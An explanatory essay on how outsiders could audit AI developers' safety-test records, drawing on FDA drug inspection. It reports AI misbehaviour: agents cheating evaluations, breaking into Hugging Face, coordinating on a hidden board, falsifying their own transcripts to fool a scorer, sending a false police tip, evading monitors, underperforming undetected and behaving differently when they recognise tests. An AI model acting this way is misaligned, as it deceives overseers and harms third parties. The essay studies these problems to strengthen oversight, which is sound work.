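If the hashes of the tested and deployed weights differ, the reason may be harmless. Companies often compress weights to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the hash and may slightly change the model's behaviour. The developer would then have to document the conversion and test the result. It should also keep the tested weights so that someone can repeat the test later, as laboratories keep tablets from a bioequivalence study.

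A reviewer without access to the weights can only compare the models' behaviour. She could ask both models the same few hundred questions many times and compare how often each answer appears. A clear difference would show that something had changed. Similar answers would be weaker evidence that the models were the same, because a little extra training could affect sabotage without changing ordinary answers. A small repeat of the sabotage test would not settle the question either. In 200 runs, a model with a sabotage rate of 0.6 percent would make about one attempt on average, and one with a rate of 1.3 percent would make between two and three.

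A model with the same weights may behave differently if its system prompt, tools or safety filters change. In a cybersecurity exercise it described in August 2026, UK AISI switched off developers' filters to measure what the models could do without them, and noted that the public does not get the models in that form. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but a reviewer checking a claim about the public product needs runs with the public settings.

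### Fraud, error or judgement?

The developer may have excluded the runs containing the 9 attempts dishonestly or by mistake. If the audit trail shows that employees marked those runs as technical failures after the scorer had flagged them, but kept other runs with the same fault and no attempt, that would look like fraud. If the software dropped every run that ended with an error, before anyone had scored it, the developer probably made a mistake in designing the test.

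Leaving out the 9 attempts might also be defensible. A careful developer might decide that the model was confused once its tools stopped working, and that its later behaviour was poor evidence of sabotage. This argument is much stronger if the developer wrote the rule before the test, applied it to every run and disclosed the exclusions. A reviewer may still disagree, but the card does not mislead readers if it gives both 0.6 and 1.3 percent and explains the difference.

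Reasonable exclusions can change a result a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues examined a customer-service test, τ-Bench Airline, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, such as ambiguous instructions or answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. They measured how often 13 agents would succeed on all five attempts at a task. The average rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent when they excluded the faulty tasks. The agents must therefore have averaged about 1.6 percent on the excluded tasks, which is consistent with correct answers often being unable to pass.

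But the search started with tasks that almost every agent failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. A developer that investigates only its bad results can produce the same bias without being dishonest.

Honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the developer. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, mention a scoring bug in one of METR's tests that understated the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent. If a reviewer finds ten unrelated mistakes that all favour the developer, chance is a poor explanation, but she would still have to rule out one-sided checking before suspecting fraud.

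She can reject the 0.6 percent figure without settling what anyone intended. Under the FDA's 1991 policy, a pattern of careless errors alone can put a company's data in doubt. Intent matters more when she decides what to read next. If the exclusions were a design mistake, she should look for other tests that used the same software. If someone hid the attempts deliberately, she has reason to doubt every figure that person could have changed.

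## What have outside reviews of AI records found?

Outsiders read AI developers' test records in 2026. Most worked for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and had been invited by a developer. They found a staff survey that the developer had miscounted, a test result that changed more than twentyfold depending on the counting rule, and transcripts that the tested models had altered. In most cases, the developer could remove parts of the findings before publication.

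### Three results from one set of runs

A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates the horizon from more than 100 coding tasks that take people a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR ran the tests itself, so it held the transcripts.

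The model often cheated, meaning it exploited a fault in the test or used a strategy the task did not allow. In one task it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests were. In another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

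| How METR counted the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three figures match the transcripts. Someone who saw only a table of passes and fails would have arrived at the highest figure, nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

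Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as failures has a different problem, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR had already used this rule for earlier models, so it did not choose the rule to suit the result. The measurement was still doubtful, though, and METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust.

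METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. So although METR had started from its own raw data, its conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's summary.

METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for secrets, and it did not change any conclusion at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

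### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, when they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their access in unusual detail.

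OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The researchers planned to spend two days at the company but spent six. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is useful for reconstructing an intrusion, but it can't show what share of the agents took part. The researchers asked how OpenAI had built the dataset and described its gaps in their drafts. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. These came from a simple search for every agent that had used a particular message board. In all, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

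Reading the logs changed the account of what had happened. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them had found the board and were using it to communicate. About 700 joined the attack, which they knew was outside their task. Most seem to have been more interested in learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, than in stealing the test answers. An AI classifier found this interest in 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and judged it the main motive of about 60, but the researchers had no time to check those labels carefully. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and a table of scores would have recorded them only as failures.

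#### Were the records complete?

To test whether their dataset was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if all 100 had matched, the true share could have been as low as 97 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces, so the researchers put their coverage of the agents' activity on the board at a little over 90 percent.

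The check resembles comparing a factory's batch records with its stock records, and it worked because the agents had left messages in a place the transcript software did not control. It could not show whether anyone had tampered with the board itself. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, but it said agents had gained administrator rights by 19 July on a system that ran the board's software, which would probably have let them edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues thought a significant alteration was unlikely, but they had no transcripts from those days because OpenAI had set 13 July as the end of the investigation.

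#### Transcripts that the agents had altered

Parts of some transcripts were false. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and they worked out how to make the log record one command while the computer ran another. The researchers found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. The classifier that counted them missed others, including one by the agent that had started the board. More skilful falsification would be harder to find.

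A reviewer who matches a figure to a transcript assumes that the transcript records what the model did. These transcripts were original records that the software wrote at the time, so they would have passed two of the FDA's five ALCOA tests but failed the one for accuracy.

#### Who read the transcripts?

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, so the researchers left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and took no payment.

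About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The researchers caught their AI readers making mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One reported that an agent had used stolen credentials and a harmless-looking description to submit malicious code, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no case of a reader lying, but were not confident they would have noticed one.

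#### What OpenAI kept out

OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It limited the researchers to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. Their private report contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained the main model involved. The researchers could state where redactions mattered. They declared that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

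The public probably lost more from the limits on scope than from the redactions. The Decoder reported that METR had called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. OpenAI's terms excluded both topics, along with earlier episodes in training since May and the later compromise of its own systems. Wijk and colleagues also admitted that they had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this had influenced some drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

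### The survey answer that was missing

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR started from that argument and asked whether the evidence supported it.

The clearest mismatch concerned a staff survey. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. It relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees about whether the model, given modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none believed it met this threshold. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 had at first given answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, and four then agreed that the threshold had not been met. The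 fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this as a no.

A single unclear answer among the 16 is enough to make the claim that nobody disagreed inaccurate, though it hardly changes the average. Anthropic also followed up only with the five employees whose answers implied more risk, so the corrections could only make the model look safer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

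The wording of the survey was a bigger weakness than the counting. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If every employee had thought the chance was 40 percent, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. The survey's title also named the relevant danger level, and its introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out.

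In its original review, METR (2026) said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. METR then wrote a second version of its review to reflect Anthropic's expected correction to the sentence about the survey. It published both versions, so readers can see the mistake as well as the correction, and recommended the original.

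#### Problems disclosed in private

An earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), dealt with the risk that the same model might sabotage Anthropic's work or its customers'. Anthropic gave METR its report's full text, including five passages it had cut from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR judged that the cuts did not keep much from the public, although it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage.

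METR learned of two other problems only from correspondence. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed on 4 percent of the environments. Anthropic staff had looked at the unscanned environments and found nothing more worrying in them than in the rest, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also told METR about faults in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden side task unnoticed. The model was probably less capable at this than the company had reported.

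That second error had made the model look more dangerous, so Anthropic was not flattering its product. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive and slightly more likely to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. It did not assess whether Anthropic should have included either problem in its report. A reviewer who compares the public version of a report with the full one can judge what the company deleted, but both versions may omit some of the most useful facts.

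METR's access has varied between reviews. For a 2025 pilot, Anthropic supplied samples of unredacted data from tests of its Claude 4 models (METR, 2025). In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. A review of this kind can find weak arguments, but it can catch a wrong figure only if the report contradicts itself.

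### Logs and tests that anyone can read

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, published in 2025, researchers led by a group at Princeton University ran 21,730 tests of AI agents without needing an invitation. They used nine models and nine benchmarks, and searched the logs with the help of an AI model. In some runs, the agent looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. In others, agents booking flights misused a customer's credit card. A score alone can hide both problems. An agent that finds the answer online gets the same mark as one that works it out, and an agent that charges the wrong card may be recorded only as having failed.

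The researchers published all their logs, so a critic can choose her own sample, dispute their labels and publish the result without permission. But the researchers tested models through the ordinary commercial service, and their logs can't be used to check a developer's claims about its internal tests.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, examined the automatic tests that the benchmark uses to decide whether a model has solved each of its 500 software problems. OpenAI had helped create the benchmark in 2024 by having human programmers screen an older set of problems. The audit reviewed 138 problems that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 82 of them (59.4 percent). These tests could reject correct solutions, so some of the models' apparent failures were faults in the benchmark.

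The 59 percent figure applies only to the problems OpenAI chose to audit. The 82 faulty problems are about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. Like the search for faults in τ-Bench Airline, the audit started with failures, so it was more likely to find tests that were too strict than too lenient. The audit also found signs that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. A developer's scores on this benchmark could therefore match its transcripts exactly and still be too high or too low. Because the problems and tests are public, outsiders could also have found the faults, and they can now check OpenAI's findings.

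### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models produced the ratings behind this figure. No outside reviewer seems to have published a check of it.

To check the figure, a reviewer would need the list of work that Anthropic rated, the definition of "led", and each rating with the records behind it. She would also need to know how the company divided its work into pieces, because splitting one large project led by Claude into ten small ones would raise the share.

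Rating errors could change the result considerably. If the rating model correctly counted all the work that Claude had led but wrongly included 10 percent of the rest, the true share would be about 18 percent instead of 26. The February figure is some evidence against an error rate this high, which would have produced a result of about 10 percent then, when Anthropic reported less than 1. That evidence is weaker if the company changed the rating model in between, or if borderline cases, which are harder to rate correctly, have become more common.

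METR has examined the related question of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark results, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

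METR also collected employees' own estimates. Those who used the most capable internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Individual output differs from a company's overall progress, and work that AI does not speed up can hold back a research team. Even so, the gap between 12 and 1.9 is a reason to be careful with any rating that a company's staff or models give their own work.

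Readers can't check METR's conclusions properly either. In the summary of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

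His second argument is serious, and drug regulators rarely face it. But it supports keeping the evidence from the public, not from a second reviewer bound to secrecy. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable.

The access did allow METR to disagree with the company on an important point. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the report but describes it as her colleagues' work, went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She wrote that Anthropic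 seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### Who decides what METR may publish?

The terms differ from one review to another.

| Review | Who supplied the evidence | What the developer could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR ran its own tests; OpenAI supplied other scores | Block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information |
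| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | OpenAI, which added transcripts after the researchers noted gaps | Redact non-public information |
| Anthropic's staff survey, May 2026 | Anthropic | Veto the whole review (it made no redactions) |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic, which supplied only its internal report | Veto or redact (it made no redactions) |
| Pace of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Anthropic, through internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information (it removed most of the key evidence) |

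Outsiders can't tell from the published reviews how often a company has used a veto, because a vetoed review would not be among them. The staff survey had some protection because Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have asked why if it had never appeared. METR's right to disclose that redactions exist has a similar effect, and is why the public knows how much is missing from the November assessment.

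Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted a looser arrangement earlier in the year. They took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

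### Who may demand the records now?

METR could examine these records because the developers agreed. An FDA inspector has legal authority under section 704, and a company that refuses an inspection commits an offence. The closest equivalent to section 704 for AI is in the European Union.

#### The European Commission

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Under article 91, it can demand a developer's technical documents and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. That seems broad enough to cover transcripts and a run registry. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk at European level, article 92 allows it to evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover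 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission decides what to request and can choose its own sample. It may also publish, though it has to protect trade secrets. But the two articles do not mention visits to a developer's offices, so the Commission's requests have the same weakness as the FDA's remote assessments: the developer selects which files to hand over. Testing the model itself avoids that problem for questions about what the model can do, but it can't reveal earlier test runs that the developer left out.

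#### American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, with each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The developer chooses what goes into the summary and may cut trade secrets, but it must describe and justify the cuts as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. The law does not set up inspections of test records, but it protects certain employees who report dangers. This could be its most useful provision for checking safety evidence, since insiders gave the FDA its first evidence against Able and Ranbaxy.

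Two other Californian bills concern who would do the checking. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register might help a developer or regulator find a competent auditor, but the bill would not require anyone to give that auditor access. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, who could use the certificate in their defence if sued. A certifying body could insist on choosing and reading transcripts before it granted a certificate, but a developer that objected could go without one.

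Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for audits, but only from 2028. METR's experience suggests looking at how much access the auditors get, since reviews with different levels of access could all be called audits. An auditor who receives a finished report and a list of answers is in the same position as Jurkovic and colleagues. One who can pick transcripts and test whether the set is complete is closer to the position of Wijk and colleagues.

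#### Voluntary promises in the United States

At the federal level, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord in September 2026, promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so an auditor will be able to read transcripts, choose her own sample and publish her findings only as far as the company agrees.

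That autumn, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had, among other things, sent a false tip about a murder case to the police in Philadelphia and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The Trump administration told AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents and to fix the problems. The government's new AI office, the Super Intelligence Force, said that Anthropic had told it the activity was over, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language article based on Bloomberg's reporting. The office did not say it had checked the logs. The police and the State Department had some records of the incidents because they had received the forms. If a model misbehaves only inside a developer's own systems, there may be no records outside the company.

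Anthropic also promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. METR's study of research speed had begun earlier, and McCandlish described it as separate from this plan. Jurkovic and colleagues noted that their October review came under older terms, without the access Anthropic has since described for independent evaluators, and that they expected different terms in future.

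Embedded evaluators could look for unreported runs, as laboratory inspectors do, but only if they can search the company's systems themselves. Wijk and colleagues spent six days inside OpenAI and had to ask its staff for each dataset. They got most of what they requested, but they could not have compelled OpenAI to hand over the transcripts from the week after 13 July.

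## Where does the comparison with drugs fail?

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a tablet dissolves at the same speed whether or not anyone is testing it. The model's test may then be invalid, meaning that it doesn't measure what people want to judge, such as how the model will behave with real customers. A drug trial can also be invalid, if it measures the wrong outcome. Accurate records don't rule out either problem, so a model could still be dangerous after a reviewer has received every transcript and confirmed that each figure in the system card is right and that no run is missing.

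### Tests that the model recognises

Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a real need for the answer. The score is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors.

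A model may recognize a test when asked but not otherwise, so evaluators also count how often its written reasoning mentions being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such mentions in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives newer Apollo figures of 41.1 percent of samples for GPT-6 Astra and 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent.

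In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo thought Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days. A reviewer could read all 10,000 transcripts, confirm the 17 cases and still not know how Astra behaves outside the test.

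A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share *a* of the runs. Then

rate in unrecognised runs = observed rate ÷ (1 − *a*)

In the earlier hypothetical system card, the model attempted sabotage in 0.6 percent of runs. If it recognised half of the runs as tests and attempted no sabotage in those, its rate in the others would be 1.2 percent, which is over the developer's limit. If it recognised nine in ten, the rate would be 6 percent. The reviewer doesn't know *a*, the share of runs the model recognised, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

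A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that found small effects. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found a compliance gap of more than 1 percent in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that voiced awareness had little effect on behaviour. But Li and colleagues report that other researchers have changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals linked to awareness. The effect evidently differs between models, so evaluators have to measure it for each one.

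Believing that a test is simulated can also make a model look worse. UK AISI found that Astra sometimes attacked external software projects in simulated cybersecurity exercises, and that it often considered whether the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes nothing is real, the result is weaker evidence of danger.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a brittle model, which reacts to some accidental feature of tests, from one that uses such features to pursue different aims in different settings. The two look the same within the tests, so more transcripts of the same kind will not show which one is under review. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator once declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs so often referred to being tested.

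Still, a reviewer needs the records to discover that a model has recognised a test. Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. Records of ordinary use can also help evaluators build more realistic tests. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work, kept each conversation up to the last step and had Astra continue it while another AI model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of these runs. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's, a difference of 53 percent. The difference was similar, at 57 percent, after OpenAI removed the cases in which either model had voiced awareness of a test. These results are better evidence than those from a test the model recognises half the time, although OpenAI's engineers are not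 typical customers.

### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

The written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes better than Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra could underperform undetected when researchers told it to, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors when they asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides coded messages in ordinary text. Most of these results come from experiments in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do but provide little evidence of how often it would do this unprompted.

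A transcript can be genuine and complete without revealing why the model acted as it did. People's notes may not give their true motives either, but an FDA inspector can compare a chromatogram with a reported figure without knowing those motives.

The reviewer can rely on the model's actions instead of its reasoning. OpenAI expects that many highly destructive actions would be visible without the reasoning. The commands a model ran are good evidence for a claim that it never disabled a safety check, but poor evidence for a claim that it lacks a dangerous skill, because a model that fails on purpose looks much like one that can't do the task. To check the second claim, evaluators need other methods, such as examining the model's internal activity, which require access to the model as well as its records.

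### Can a reviewer just rerun the test?

A generic drug company that has to repeat a bioequivalence study needs new volunteers and may need a year. An outsider with access to an AI model can often repeat a test in days without having to trust the developer's files, so the old records may seem unnecessary.

Rerunning is a real advantage, but it answers different questions.

| Question | Rerunning the test | Reading the old records |
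|---|---|---|
| How does today's model behave in this test? | Yes | Only if the model has not changed |
| Would different instructions alter the result? | Yes | Only if the developer tried them |
| Did the developer leave out bad runs? | No | Yes, if the registry is complete |
| Did an earlier version behave worse? | Only if the developer kept it | Yes |
| Did staff overrule the scorer fairly? | No | Yes |
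| What happened in a past incident? | Only by reconstruction | Yes, if the software logged it |

In the sabotage example, a rerun might reveal little about discarded runs. The card reported 6 attempts in 1,000 runs, while the full records gave a rate of 1.3 percent. If that is the model's true rate, a fresh test of 1,000 runs would produce 13 attempts on average and would have about a 15 percent chance of coming in below the 1 percent limit. Even if the rerun produced 13 attempts, the developer could reasonably blame chance, since two such tests of the same model with 19 attempts between them would split at least as unevenly as 13 to 6 about one time in six. The registry would show the missing runs immediately.

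A faithful rerun also needs the original settings. When UK AISI did not tell Astra whether the internet was off limits, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated exercises. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the model did so in 2 of 500. A reviewer who rebuilt this test from a short description could easily use the wrong instructions and get the wrong result.

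Earlier versions of a model are harder to recover. OpenAI notes that the figures for older models in its system card may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. If a developer has deleted the original version, nobody can rerun it. Keeping the weights would solve that problem, but reviewers still wouldn't know how many tests the company ran before it found a good result.

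### Tests that change with each model

A generic drug has to meet limits set before the company began its study. Doctors have also studied harms such as liver damage for decades and know how to measure them. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the lack of comparable indicators for catastrophic AI risks as one of the two greatest obstacles to FDA-style approval, the other being enforcement of rigorous testing and restrictions on development. Nobody can assign probabilities to some of these risks, and there may be others that nobody has thought of yet.

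AI developers also keep changing their tests. For Astra, OpenAI dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models did too well on them, and increased the number of misbehaviour categories it tracked from 6 to 11. It warned that readers should not generally compare its new safety scores with those in earlier cards. Within three weeks of publication, it also updated some of the alignment tests and corrected Astra's health scores, which came from a misconfigured test.

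Some of this change is desirable. A reviewer learns little from a test that every model passes, and a model cannot have trained on a new test. OpenAI built two of its tests after it had finished training Astra. In one of them, Astra tried to get around a warning or restriction in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for Sol.

A reviewer can check records even when there is no agreed endpoint, as long as the developer wrote down its plan before the test. FDA inspectors at trial sites similarly compare a doctor's conduct with the protocol and leave others to judge the science. Because AI safety tests keep changing, a developer can choose between tests as well as between runs, which makes the surrounding records more important. If it tried four versions of a sabotage test and published only the least worrying result, it could report every figure accurately and still mislead readers.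 The reviewer would need a dated list of all four versions, just as the FDA asks generic drug companies for their failed studies.

She still could not tell from the records alone whether a sabotage rate of 0.6 percent is safe enough. Even a valid limit for one product may not apply to a modified version of it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that people who build on a model can change its risks by training it further or giving it new tools.

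### Developers have no approval to lose

A drug company that cannot satisfy the FDA about its data cannot sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto based on the results, and argue that the two reinforce each other. The regulator can insist on good tests because it needs them for its decision. The company runs more tests than it otherwise would because the regulator usually sets a higher standard than the company's own managers do. Because new drugs are the most profitable, the company also has a reason to protect its reputation for the next application.

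Most AI developers can release a model without anyone's approval. If a reviewer discovers that the sabotage rate was 1.3 percent instead of 0.6, the developer may correct the model card, but it does not automatically lose anything. It also faces nothing like the FDA's Application Integrity Policy, which can require a company to show that its other data are reliable before the agency will review them.

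This difference damages the comparison most, but it does not make inspection pointless. In 1906 Congress gave the federal government power to inspect drugs already on the market and remove them. For about three decades, the government had this power but no veto over new drugs before they were sold. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, but the FDA approved drugs without routinely checking raw data until the mid-1970s, about four decades after review began.

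### Too many transcripts and too few inspectors

The practical objections concern the volume of records, the pace of releases, trade secrets and staff.

A much larger set of transcripts doesn't require a much larger sample. To rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a problem that affects 1 percent or more of transcripts, a reviewer has to read about 300 at random and find no examples, whether the set contains 54,218 or a million. Rarer problems require larger samples. If the 34 serious cases OpenAI's monitor flagged were the only ones among its 54,218 simulated tasks, she would have to read about 4,600 transcripts for a 95 percent chance of finding even one. She would need an AI scanner to narrow the search, and her review would then be subject to the scanner's weaknesses.

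The pace of releases is a bigger problem. The FDA's manufacturing reviewers normally have 60 days just to decide whether to request a visit, while Apollo had three days to test Astra. But inspectors could do much of the checking between releases, as FDA inspectors visit factories between applications. If they had already examined the test software, the registry and the handling of exclusions, only the new results would need a quick check. Some errors would still be found late. OpenAI, for example, corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after it released the model.

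A duty of confidentiality can protect trade secrets, as it does in drug inspections, but AI records can contain more dangerous material, such as a working cyberattack. Inspectors would therefore need secure premises and perhaps security clearances. These requirements would make inspectors harder to recruit.

Finding qualified inspectors may be the hardest part. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Public agencies cannot match the pay. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies in 2022. An AI inspectorate could be far smaller, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and checking a registry takes less specialised knowledge than designing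 a test for deception. It would still need some experts who can recognise subtle sabotage. The FDA's own inspections have gaps where inspectors are few or look only at the records they understand.

### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

The proposal dates to at least 2023, when the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus recommended an FDA-like system to Congress. That December, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew lessons from the FDA for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. Contributors to that work later argued in a Tech Policy Press interview, *An FDA for AI?*, that an approval gate gives the regulator valuable information before a risk spreads and makes the developer prove safety.

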